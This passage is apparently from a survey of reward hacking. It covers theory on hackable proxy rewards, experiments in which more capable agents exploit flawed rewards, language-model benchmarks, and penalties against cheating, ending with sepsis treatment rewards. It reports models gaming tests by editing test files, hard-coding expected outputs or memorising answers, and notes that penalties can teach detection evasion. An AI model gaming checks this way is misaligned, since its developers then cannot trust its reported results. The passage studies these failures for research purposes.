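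Skalse and Abate (2023) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also correctly rank the imperfect policies that training might produce. A hard limit ranks policies by safety until they meet the limit and by task performance after that. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward almost never produces the same ranking.

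### A reward that omits one harm

Suppose the delivery robot can break the vase or scratch the floor. It always delivers the box, which earns 10 points, and the designers truly care about both harms equally, at 40 points each. They penalise only the vase. If v is the chance of a breakage and f the chance of a scratch, the returns are:

- true return: 10 − 40v − 40f
- proxy return: 10 − 40v

| How the robot moves the box | v | f | Proxy return | True return |
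|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries it | 0.10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Drags it | 0.05 | 0.20 | 8 | 0 |

Switching from carrying to dragging raises the proxy return by 2 points and lowers the true return by 6, so the proxy is hackable. Doubling the vase penalty makes this worse, because dragging then beats carrying by 4 points on the proxy.

The obvious repair is to penalise scratches as well. With a floor penalty of 20 points, dragging scores 4 on the proxy and carrying scores 6, which is the right order. But if the robot can drag the box more gently, with v at 0.05 and f at 0.08, dragging scores 6.4 on the proxy and 4.8 on the true reward, so the worse policy again gets the higher proxy score. Only a floor penalty of exactly 40 ensures that no pair of policies is ranked in the wrong order.

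The reason is that expected return is linear. Any policy's return under a reward R is a weighted sum,

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

where F(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. A given change in these visit counts therefore has the same effect on the return wherever it starts. With only the vase penalised, a change that prevents one breakage per hundred trips and causes two extra scratches always gains 0.4 points on the proxy and loses 0.4 in truth. If the designers can't rule out small changes to the policy in any direction, some small change will make this trade. To prevent all such trades, the proxy has to price every behaviour in the same proportions as the true reward.

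So no range of penalty weights is safe under this definition, even when the code records every harm. But the definition doesn't measure the size of the loss. With a floor penalty of 39, switching from carrying to a policy that halves the breakages can lower true return by at most about 0.05 points.

### Restricting the available policies

A proxy can be unhackable, however, if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that either cleans or skips each of three rooms, so it has eight policies. The true reward is 1 point per clean room. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, because no set of clean rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on it than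 cleaning the other two rooms, which earns more true reward.

The unhackable proxy still gives the robot no reason to clean the kitchen. It also stops being unhackable once the robot can randomise. Always cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, while cleaning only the attic half the time and nothing the other half scores 0.5 on both.

Skalse and colleagues proved that a finite list of policies always allows some unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the proof also needs the policies' visit counts not to all lie on a single line, a condition that is usually met. The result is hard to use in practice because the proof builds the proxy from the true reward, and designers who could write down the true reward wouldn't need a proxy.

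The theorem still applies under some other restrictions, such as allowing only policies close to the best one or only policies that almost always take the same action in each state, because both sets contain open sets. A hard limit on breakages usually leaves an open set too. A robot limited to policies that break the vase on fewer than 5% of trips can still trade a few breakages for many scratches.

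### The experiments of Pan and colleagues

The theorem shows that harmful switches exist, but a weak agent might never find them. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested whether more capable agents find them more often. They wrote nine faulty proxies for four simulated environments: highway traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, the video game Riverraid, and blood glucose control in type 1 diabetes.

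Some proxy rewards had the wrong weights, such as too small a penalty for acceleration. Others used the wrong concept, such as average speed in place of commuting time. One had the wrong scope, because it measured speed only near the point where cars merge. Pan and colleagues trained policy networks of different sizes on these proxies and scored the results with the true reward. The largest networks were between a hundred and ten thousand times as big as the smallest.

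Larger networks tended to earn more proxy reward and less true reward. The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those it dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size. In the clearest case, the agent controlled a car joining a highway, and its proxy was the average speed of all cars. Smaller networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger ones stopped the car on the ramp. The many cars already on the highway then kept moving fast, which raised the average speed, but the average commute time also rose because the stopped car never arrived.

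Pan and colleagues varied the agent's capability in ways other than network size. In the traffic simulator, they rounded its accelerations to coarser or finer steps, and finer steps lowered the true reward while leaving the proxy reward about the same. In Riverraid, where the proxy penalised jerky movement too lightly, longer training at first raised both rewards and then lowered the true one.

A designer who tests small networks and extrapolates would miss the sudden drops. Checking that the proxy and true rewards are positively correlated wouldn't be enough either, because in most of the environments they stayed correlated even where the agent was hacking. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with a trusted policy's, but every detector did poorly in at least one environment.

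In the pandemic and glucose results, it isn't obvious that the larger networks behaved worse. In the pandemic simulator, the agent could raise, lower or keep the level of restrictions each day. Its proxy reward covered infections and the severity of restrictions, but omitted political cost. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before many people were visibly ill, and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. The true reward fell because early restrictions are unpopular, but a public health official might still prefer that policy.

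In the glucose simulator, the agent chose an insulin dose every five minutes. The proxy reward was based on the patient's health risk and the "true" reward on the cost of treatment, which might matter to a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one avoided visit would pay for about 4,200 units, but the larger network's treatment still cost more overall. Larger networks therefore did better on the proxy and worse on the true reward, although the policy classed as reward hacking was the medically safer one.

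### Do stronger language models exploit rewards more?

Research from 2025 and 2026 on language models has produced mixed results. They are easier to understand if we consider whether the model could have earned the full reward without gaming it.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in standard programming tasks to contradict the written instructions and told the models to follow the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, and GPT-5, the strongest one tested, passed 76% of the tasks in one set. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7.

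*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend on tasks with honest solutions. Coding agents built 30 programs, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature by itself, while hidden tests combined the same features. Nearly all agents did well on the visible tests, and the stronger models had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden scores. No model's gap reached zero, and longer searches for a solution didn't reliably shrink it. A gap can come from an inability to make features work together, so the trend may partly reflect the stronger models' programming skill. But some cases were clearly exploits, such as one agent's 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of memorised test inputs.

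Capability makes exploits easier to find, but it also makes honest work easier. Contrary to what Pan and colleagues found, *Honesty Is a Race* reports that a model that was better at producing checkable evidence for its answers bluffed less. The traffic agent had no such alternative, because merging as intended could never match the average speed it got by blocking the ramp.

If this explanation is right, models should cheat more when the honest solution gets harder and the exploit stays the same. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested this with 13 models, and none cheated less on the harder versions of its tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's cheating rate rose from 0% to 1.8%, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 0% to 1.2%. These two rises are too small to be conclusive on their own, but the pattern across all 13 models is conclusive. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) also found more hacking on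 harder tasks for most of the five models it tested. A stronger model may therefore cheat less on today's tasks but start cheating again on harder ones.

Studies that vary only a model's size don't agree on a direction:

- In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) ended training with a hacking rate of 8%, compared with 45 to 50% for models of 7 to 8 billion.
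- In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models hacked less, but a 32-billion-parameter model still had a rate of 11.9% under the best reward and cleanest data.
- In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which used a medical task and a weak grader, exploitation grew at a similar rate during training for models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

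Training may affect exploit rates more than model size does. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for a sibling model trained with more reinforcement learning, but does not infer a general effect of scale from comparisons between models. *EvilGenie* (2025) found no significant trend over time across developers, though rates fell among Anthropic's reasoning models.

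Stricter instructions can also reduce cheating. On one of Zhong and colleagues' sets, they cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported that models which exploited scoring code could also recognise that users didn't want this. A model's cheating rate therefore depends on more than its ability. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) treats it as settled that models can game rewards, and identifies how they behave under natural conditions as the main uncertainty. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that more capable models may put more effort into hiding what they do, which could make this behaviour harder to measure.

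### A possible hack may never happen

Skalse and colleagues say that a hackable reward doesn't guarantee hacking, because their definition counts some pairs of policies that training would never visit. For example, a dishwashing robot might in principle neglect the dishes and solve climate change instead. That policy would score badly on the proxy reward and well on the true reward. Switching from it to washing dishes would therefore count as harmful under the definition, although nobody needs to worry about that switch.

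*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that the effect of a reward error depends jointly on the proxy, the initial policy and the learning algorithm, and that some errors help. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained a neural policy against an imperfect checker and tracked both the acceptance rate and true correctness. The checker accepted some wrong answers from the start, but true correctness began to fall only later, while the acceptance rate was still rising, so stopping early would have avoided the decline.

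This is a fair reply to anyone who reads the theorem as a prediction, but it gives designers no way to calculate the risk in advance. Skalse and colleagues suggest weighting each harmful switch between policies by the probability that training makes it, which would require a much better theory of how training changes policies. Stopping early requires measuring the true reward at least occasionally, and good measurements so far may give little warning, because Pan and colleagues found that the true reward can drop suddenly.

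### Staying close to a known policy

A designer could also guard against the stopped car by penalising the agent for straying from ordinary driving, since human drivers hardly ever park on a ramp indefinitely. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) turned this idea into a weaker definition of hacking in *Correlated Proxies*. They start from a base policy, such as normal human driving, and require the proxy to be correlated with the true reward in the situations that policy encounters. Hacking then means that optimising the proxy gives a lower true return than the base policy.

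They proved a lower bound on the improvement. If r is the correlation, and both gains are measured in standard deviations of the rewards under the base policy, then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

Here χ² (chi-squared) measures how differently the two policies distribute their time over states and actions. It is zero if they match and grows quickly when the new policy often does something the base policy rarely does. If the base policy parks on the ramp 1% of the time and the new policy does so 50% of the time, χ² is about 24.

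With r at 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 with a χ² of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5. If the same proxy gain requires a χ² of 4, the bound falls to −0.25, which no longer rules out a loss.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in the glucose simulator, with the roles reversed from Pan and colleagues' version: the true reward was the patient's health, and the proxy gave priority to saving money on insulin. They also used the pandemic simulator. Higher (less negative) true returns are better:

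| Policy | Glucose (thousands) | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | −12.3 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −599.0 | −29.6 |
| Kept close in its actions (best result) | −73.4 | −12.2 |
| Kept close in the states and actions it visits (best result) | −47.6 | −11.2 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 | −2.7 |

Keeping the actions similar prevented disaster but brought almost no improvement. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks close to the base policy, but the small differences add up until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. Language model developers usually penalise differences in actions. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the two methods are equivalent, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for agents that take many steps.

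The method needs an acceptable base policy, and its guarantee is only relative to that policy. If the base policy scratches floors, the new one may too. Designers must also set the strength of the penalty for straying from the base policy. The theory gives a formula for this, but it depends on the proxy's correlation with a true reward that designers may be unable to measure. The strengths reported in the table are those that did best on the true reward. Staying close to the base policy can also rule out large improvements, as the pandemic results suggest. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) extends the approach by training against a set of plausible proxies, but these must still correlate sufficiently with the true reward.

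### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that an agent treat its reward as evidence about what its designers want, rather than take it literally. Designers write a reward with particular situations in mind, so the agent can use it to infer what they want in those situations and remain uncertain about what they want in others.

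The method assumes that designers are more likely to write a proxy if it produces truly good behaviour in the training environment. In symbols,

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return of the behaviour the proxy produces in training)

where β (beta) sets how competent the agent assumes the designer to be. The agent uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the proxy to a probability for each possible true reward.

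Suppose the delivery robot's designers tested it only in carpeted rooms, where dragging a box does no damage. A reward that ignores scratches and one that subtracts 40 points for them produce the same behaviour there, so the missing penalty isn't evidence about whether scratches matter to the designers. On a bare floor, carrying the box is worth 6 points under either reward, while dragging it is worth 8 under the first and 0 under the second. A robot that plans for the worst case therefore carries the box, even though nobody wrote a penalty for scratches.

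Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer's reward covered grass, dirt and a target. The training maps had no lava, but 5% of the squares in the test maps were lava. An agent that took the reward literally often crossed the lava, while one that used inverse reward design and worst-case planning mostly avoided it. In another version, two sensors whose readings had always matched in training gave conflicting readings on the new squares, and the cautious agent went to a target that both sensors recognised. Results were considerably worse when the designer's reward relied on a classifier that could mistake lava for a target.

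Worst-case planning makes the agent avoid everything unfamiliar, including things the designers would have liked, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. They suggest that the agent could ask the designer questions instead. The method also requires the set of rewards the agent considers to include one close to the true reward. Their experiments used only simple rewards on small maps.

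A similar weakness affects methods that measure uncertainty more directly. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces the weight of a reward when several value estimates, or several simulated human raters, disagree about it. This cut hacking by up to 93.6% in the tests, but it assumes that larger errors in the reward come with more disagreement. If every rater overlooks the scratched floor, they will not disagree about it, so their ratings will not reduce the reward's weight.

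Inverse reward design works better for situations the designers never tested than for mistakes they made in situations they did test. If the training room had a bare floor and the designers didn't notice the scratches, the robot would treat the missing penalty as evidence that scratches don't matter.

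## Can the gaming itself be penalised away?

Developers who can't write a reward without loopholes can still check for the cheats they know about. When they train a language model on programming tasks, for example, they can check whether an answer tampers with the tests and subtract points if it does. This is an ordinary penalty applied to detected cheats, and format penalties for answers to medical questions work the same way. The size of the penalty still matters, but in this case a short calculation gives a lower limit.

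### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose an answer earns 1 point if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails, and the check subtracts λ points from every answer obtained by cheating. An honest pass earns 1, a cheating pass earns 1 − λ, and an honest failure earns 0. On a problem the model can't solve honestly, the only alternative to cheating is to fail, so cheating earns more whenever λ is below 1.

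A smaller penalty can be enough on problems the model can solve. The training method GRPO encourages attempts that score above their group's average. With λ at 0.5, a group of five honest passes, two cheats and one failure has an average of 0.75, so training discourages the cheats, which earn 0.5. If the group has one honest pass, two cheats and five failures, the average is 0.25 and training encourages the cheats. With λ above 1, a cheat has the lowest score in any group, so training never favours it. But if every attempt cheats, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from the penalty.

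The check may also miss some cheats. If it catches a share d of them, a cheating pass earns 1 − dλ on average, so λ must be above 1/d for that average to be negative. *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025) reports a training run that failed for this reason. A small model, Qwen3-4B, earned 3 points for a correct program and 0.5 for correct formatting, but it could also get the 3 points by replacing the function that ran the tests. Without a penalty, it learned to do this within about 100 training steps and ended up cheating 79% of the time.

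The penalty was 3 points, which cancels the reward for passing. With a perfect check, cheating fell to about zero, and the model solved at least as many problems as one trained without the loophole. When the check was wrong 10% of the time, a cheating answer earned 0.5 points if caught and 3.5 if not, an average of 0.8, while an honest failure earned 0.5. Cheating took hold in one of three runs. Any penalty above 3.33 points would have made cheating score worse on average than an honest failure, and a penalty of 4 points would have lowered the average for cheating to −0.1.

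The calculation shows when training can favour cheating, but not whether it will. That was the only penalised run to end with more than 20% cheating, even though Wong and colleagues also tested checks that were right only 70% of the time. Results varied a lot between runs with identical settings, and three runs per setting are too few to estimate how often a weak penalty fails.

### A number puzzle with editable tests

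*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which cheating is easy to measure. The model must use arithmetic to combine a few given numbers into a target number. It receives one file for its solution and another with the test, and returns both, so it can pass by solving the puzzle or by tampering with the files. A separate program checks the answer against the original puzzle and provides the true reward.

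Before reinforcement learning, the models were trained to imitate about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2% of these solutions cheated, but they stayed in the data because a common filter was used that keeps every solution that passes the test. One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, didn't learn to cheat when it went straight to reinforcement learning. When it imitated these solutions first, it ended up cheating on 96% of the puzzles.

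Khalifa and colleagues then repeated the reinforcement learning with a flat penalty of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 points for passing by cheating. Cheating fell below 20% with all three, and larger penalties worked better. The true reward recovered and continued to improve. All three penalties are below 1, so cheating still earned more than an honest failure. The penalties probably worked because the model could solve most of the puzzles honestly. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples before the imitation stage, the same model solved about 78% of the puzzles.

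The penalty also reduced cheating on other programming tests, where the model had mostly cheated differently, by writing the answers to visible tests into its code. On HumanEval, cheats made up 38% of the solutions that passed the visible tests without a penalty and 15% with the largest penalty. On LeetCodeDataset, the share dropped from 14% to 3%. This suggests that the penalty weakened a general tendency to cheat. It didn't remove that tendency, since the HumanEval rate was still above the 3% measured before any of this training. Another language model identified the cheating on these tests, and its agreement with human reviewers ranged from moderate to substantial.

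In this experiment, Khalifa and colleagues gave penalties an important advantage by using the true reward to decide which answers to penalise, so the check never made a mistake. They argue that developers wouldn't need the true reward in practice, because cheating on this task requires changing one of the files, which a simple comparison with the originals would reveal. That is convincing for this task, but comparing files can't detect a program that contains memorised answers. The task also covers only obvious cheating in a single reply, not cheating spread over a long piece of work.

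Khalifa and colleagues found that removing the cheating examples from the imitation data worked better than a penalty. It kept cheating near zero and gave the highest true reward of any method they tested. Instructions not to tamper with the test reduced cheating faster than the penalties did, but the stricter version drove the true reward to zero. Khalifa and colleagues recommend filtering the data where possible and using a penalty otherwise.

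### Results with weak and strong penalties

Smaller penalties did much worse in Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*. They trained Qwen3-8B on harder programming problems, with a prompt that allowed shortcuts, so the rates of cheating say little about ordinary use. A detector gave each answer a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it was to be a cheat, and the penalty was λ times that score. Some of the training runs included problems with wrong tests, which no honest solution could pass. Every 20 training steps, each model attempted the same 60 new problems, all with correct tests. The table gives averages over steps 20 to 120:

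| Training problems | λ | Passing answers that cheated | Attempts that passed honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some with wrong tests | 0 | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| Some with wrong tests | 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| Some with wrong tests | 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| Some with wrong tests | 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% |
| All with correct tests | 0 | 85.1% | 8.3% |
| All with correct tests | 2 | 2.4% | 28.7% |
| All with correct tests | 10 | 4.7% | 28.7% |

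With λ at 0.5, the penalty had almost no effect here, although it worked on the number puzzles. The difference makes sense if the model rarely had an honest way to pass. The detector gave cheating passes an average score of 0.88, so their average reward was still 0.56, compared with about −0.08 for failed attempts. Even with λ at 1, cheating passes averaged about 0.11, because the detector's average score for them was below 1. With λ at 2 and the same scores, they would have averaged about −0.8.

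Longer training widened the gap between the weaker penalties. With λ at 0.5, cheating rose to about 95% of passing answers. With λ at 1, it fell to 7% by step 120 and later disappeared. Jiang and colleagues also tried a second detector, which gave cheats lower scores. With λ at 1, about half the passing answers were still cheats after the longer training. But with λ at 0.5, the second detector led to less cheating than the first, even though its penalties were lighter. They couldn't explain this result, and it doesn't follow from the calculation.

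Jiang and colleagues tested λ at 0.5 and 1 only with the wrong tests included, and λ at 2 only without them, so the table doesn't allow a direct comparison of λ at 1 with λ at 2. But a large penalty didn't have to reduce honest work. With λ at 2 or 10, the model passed honestly about three times as often as it did without a penalty, presumably because cheating no longer displaced attempts that might have succeeded.

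### When the check penalises honest answers

A very large λ would seem to be the safe choice, but it also magnifies false alarms. Suppose the model solves a share q of problems when it tries honestly, and the check wrongly penalises a share f of its honest attempts. An honest attempt then earns q − fλ on average. If an empty answer earns 0 and never triggers the check, trying is worthwhile only when λ is below q/f. Together with the lower limit, this gives

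1/d < λ < q/f

With a success rate of 30% and a check that catches 90% of cheats, λ has to be above 1.1 to deter cheating. If 2% of honest attempts trigger false alarms, λ also has to be below 15 to keep the model trying. This upper limit falls to 3 at a false alarm rate of 10% and to 1 at 30%, where no penalty can meet both conditions.

Something like this happened in ten of the longer runs by Jiang and colleagues. With λ at 10, the second detector subtracted an average of 2 points from honest passing answers late in the first 120 training steps, twice the reward for passing. The share of attempts with no solution rose from 41% at step 120 to 90% at step 360, and honest passes fell from 18.5% to 2.2%. Cheating also disappeared, so anyone who tracked only the cheating rate would have considered the penalty a success. In matching runs with the first detector, which subtracted an average of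 only 0.05 points from honest passes, the model still passed honestly 22% of the time at the end.

The false alarms seem to have caused the collapse, since it didn't happen when Jiang and colleagues retrained the second detector on more complete labels and kept λ at 10. With λ at 2, honest passes were about 17% late in training even with the original detector. Wong and colleagues also found that less accurate checks were associated with worse programming performance. They tried leaving flagged answers out of training instead of penalising them. This harmed programming performance slightly less, but cheating took hold in four of those runs, compared with one of the runs with a penalty.

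A penalty on what a detector flags can also teach a model to avoid detection instead of cheating less.

### Adding penalties as new tricks appear

A check for tampered files doesn't help when the reward comes from a model of human preferences and nobody knows in advance which habits that model will overrate. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) adds penalties during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent replies with their reward scores and can propose one new penalty for a habit that the reward seems to favour. A second model checks every reply against the current list, and each match lowers the reply's reward by 0.5 points.

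The penalties were tested on a model that writes replies to patients in counselling conversations, with a reward learned from psychologists' preferences. Without penalties, the reward kept rising while the score on a separate benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to about 3.4. About 60% of replies ended up starting with "Okay". With the penalties, the benchmark score peaked at 3.92 and stayed around 3.8. The results on short stories were similar. Language models judged the benchmarks, so these scores are also only proxies for good counselling or good writing.

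Adding more and more penalties can make a model too cautious, as Krishnan and Evans found with their model for writing social media posts. Baldo and colleagues limit this by dropping a penalty once no reply in the sample triggers it. The list of penalties still tended to grow, because the most common habits never quite disappeared.

They also tried to repair the reward model by retraining it on about 15,000 extra pairs of replies chosen to correct the habits already found. The policy exploited the new reward model too, mostly through different habits, as one would expect from the theorem on hackable rewards. The evolving penalties are similarly limited because they can target a habit only after it has appeared in the replies. This matters little for "Okay" but more for a rare piece of dangerous advice.

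### Letting an algorithm set the penalty

In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared a penalty set by hand with one that adjusts itself. They start with a language model that has learned to exploit its reward, and compare its answers with those it gave before reinforcement learning to reconstruct a reward that would explain the change. They then divide that reward into small features and use known examples of hacking to find the features that contribute unusually much to hacking, which separates the reward into a clean part and a hacking part.

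One version subtracts a fixed multiple of the hacking part. Another sets a ceiling on its average and enforces it with a Lagrange multiplier. A simpler version just removes the hacking part from the reward, with no penalty. Each column comes from a different test:

| Method | True reward | Win rate at equal length | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.52 | 50.0% | 23.4% |
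| Hacking part removed | 4.21 | 63.5% | 10.8% |
| Fixed penalty | 4.38 | 67.2% | 8.2% |
| Adaptive penalty | 4.35 | 68.5% | 8.8% |

The fixed and adaptive penalties did about equally well, so the advantage of the adaptive one is that developers don't have to choose a penalty weight. They still have to choose the ceiling, which Beigi and colleagues typically set at 10 to 20% of the original hacking contribution. Removing the hacking part of the reward accounts for about 80% of the gain in true reward that the fixed penalty achieved.

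Both penalties depend on the reconstruction. Beigi and colleagues need roughly 100 to 500 examples of each kind of hacking, so somebody has to recognise each kind first. The ceiling also covers only hacking that the chosen features measure, so a new trick that uses other features wouldn't count towards it.

### Staying near the original model

Developers can avoid naming any cheats by penalising the model for moving away from a reference model, usually a copy made before reinforcement learning. For an answer y, the reward becomes

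r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

where π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give to the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the reference model would give an answer 1% of the time and the trained model gives it 50% of the time, the penalty is β × log 50, or about 3.9β. Averaged over the trained model's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, so developers often call this a KL penalty.

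In theory, the best policy under this reward multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the reference model cheats 0.1% of the time on a problem and otherwise fails, and cheating earns 1 point. With β at 0.1, the best policy cheats about 96% of the time. With β at 1, it cheats only 0.27% of the time. But a β high enough to keep the cheat rare would also hold back an honest solution that the reference model finds 0.1% of the time, because the penalty depends only on how much the probability changed.

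Moderate values of β had small benefits in experiments. In the runs by Jiang and colleagues without a cheating penalty, raising β from 0.0001 to 0.1 only reduced the cheating share from 91% to 85%. Beigi and colleagues found that a KL penalty raised the true reward from 3.52 to 3.78, much less than their own methods did. It also lowered correct refusals of harmful requests from 89.8% to 88.2%.

### Putting a ceiling on the reward

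Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, found that in their experiments hacking tended to begin once the score from a learned reward model passed a certain level. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 helped, and so did simply capping the score. Their own method replaces the score r with

σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt and σ is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. The result is the probability, according to the reward model, that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference. Moving from a lead of 0 to a lead of 2 raises the reward from 0.5 to 0.88, but moving from 4 to 6 adds less than 0.02. The model therefore has little to gain from the very high scores, where the reward model is least reliable.

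After one pass through the training data, a model trained on the ordinary score beat the starting model in only 0.1% of comparisons, adjusted for length, while a model trained on the bounded score won 70.8%. But when Fu and colleagues chose the best checkpoint from each run, the win rates were 70.5% with the ordinary score and 69.4% with the bounded one. The bound gave developers more time to stop training before the model got worse, which is useful if they can't measure true quality often, but it didn't improve the best checkpoint. Fu and colleagues still expect hacking to appear if training goes on long enough.

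A ceiling on the reward weakens the incentive to improve a good answer, because an excellent one earns hardly more. It also doesn't prevent test tampering, since a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing already has a ceiling, which a model can reach by cheating.

### When a cheating penalty is worth using

The evidence for a cheating penalty is strongest when the cheat leaves a trace that a program can check exactly, such as an edited test file, and the model can often succeed honestly. The penalty must then be large enough to cancel the reward for passing, with a margin for missed cheats, or somewhat smaller if honest success is common. Khalifa, Wong and Jiang and their colleagues all applied the penalty from the start of reinforcement learning, so their experiments provide little evidence about a model that already cheats almost every time.

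Making the tests read-only where possible, as Khalifa and colleagues recommend, is better than penalising edits to them, but it isn't enough alone. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, the model couldn't edit the tests, but without a penalty it still cheated in more than 80% of its passing answers, by hard-coding expected outputs or handling the visible examples as special cases.

When the check is less reliable, developers need to count honest successes and empty answers as well as cheats, and to judge a sample of answers using a method that the reward doesn't use. All three groups could do this because a program can run hidden tests in seconds. There is no hidden test for a counselling reply, and a wrong judgement about which habits are harmful becomes part of the penalty.

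## What goes wrong when treatment policies are trained with penalties?

Researchers train treatment policies offline, on records of what doctors did, and then use more of the same records to estimate how well the policies would have worked. This makes a badly chosen penalty hard to notice. It also makes a bad reward hard to tell apart from bad data, because both can lead to the same strange doses.

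### A reward for treating sepsis

Much of this research concerns sepsis, a severe infection that makes organs fail. Apart from antibiotics, the main treatments are intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Doctors disagree on the best doses for a particular patient. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017), Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues trained a policy on data from 17,898 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records.

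They split each record, which covers up to 72 hours, into four-hour windows. The state is a list of 48 numbers for the window, including age, blood pressure and blood test results. The action is a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor. Each dose is either zero or one of four levels, so there are 25 possible actions. The reward after each window is

r = −0.025 × [SOFA unchanged and above 0] − 0.125 × (change in SOFA) − 2 × tanh(change in lactate)

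Square brackets equal 1 when the condition inside them is true and 0 otherwise. SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) is a score from 0 to 24 for how badly six organ systems are failing. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. The function tanh levels off at −1 and 1, so a change in lactate can't add or subtract more than 2 points. At the end of the record, the policy earns 15 points if the patient survived intensive care and loses 15 if the patient died.

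A neural network learns to estimate the return from each action in each state. For every recorded window, training moves this estimate towards the reward that followed plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next window. The finished policy picks the action with the highest estimate. Doctors may rarely have tried that action, and because the policy never treats anyone during training, no new experience corrects an estimate that is too high.

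Raghu and colleagues chose these weights after trying several sets, and kept the intermediate rewards small so that they wouldn't outweigh the final one. The weights still have some odd effects. If lactate is in the usual unit, millimoles per litre, a rise of 1 lowers the reward by 1.52 points, about as much as a 12-point rise in SOFA, which is half the scale. A patient whose SOFA score stays at 20 loses 0.025 points per window, the same as a patient whose score stays at 2.

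The cap on the lactate term also creates a loophole. If lactate rises by 4 in one window, the policy loses 2.0 points. If it then falls by 1 in each of the next four windows, the policy gains 6.1 points. The policy ends up 4.1 points ahead with lactate back where it started, like the bicycle that earned reward by riding in circles. Potential-based shaping would rule this out. Raghu and colleagues don't report a policy that exploited this loophole. Three such cycles, the most that fit into 72 hours, would earn less than the 30 points that separate survival from death.

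A policy can also change the SOFA score without changing the patient's health, because the score counts the vasopressor dose as a sign of heart and circulation failure. A patient on a high dose gets 4 points, while a patient with low blood pressure and no vasopressor gets 1. If the score is updated every window, stopping the drug can improve it by 3 points even as the patient's blood pressure falls. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026), a simulator for testing treatment policies, uses a smoothed version of SOFA as the reward and subtracts a further penalty for vasopressors, so a high dose can count twice. It keeps lactate out of the reward and tracks it separately as a measure of safety, so the policy has no incentive to game it.

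Later studies often reuse the 2017 formula, with or without its weights. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) kept all three weights and the 15-point final reward. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gave changes in SOFA eight times the weight, raised the final reward to 25 points, and subtracted 0.1 points for each point of SOFA in every window. Both sets of weights came from trial and error, so they are weak evidence of how doctors would weigh a failing organ against a rise in lactate.

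*Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) added a 10-point penalty for breaking sepsis treatment guidelines. To keep training stable, it multiplies the total reward by 0.1 and clips the result to between −2 and 2. A death alone then counts as −1.5. A death after a guideline violation would count as −2.5, but clipping raises it to −2, which removes half of the guideline penalty.

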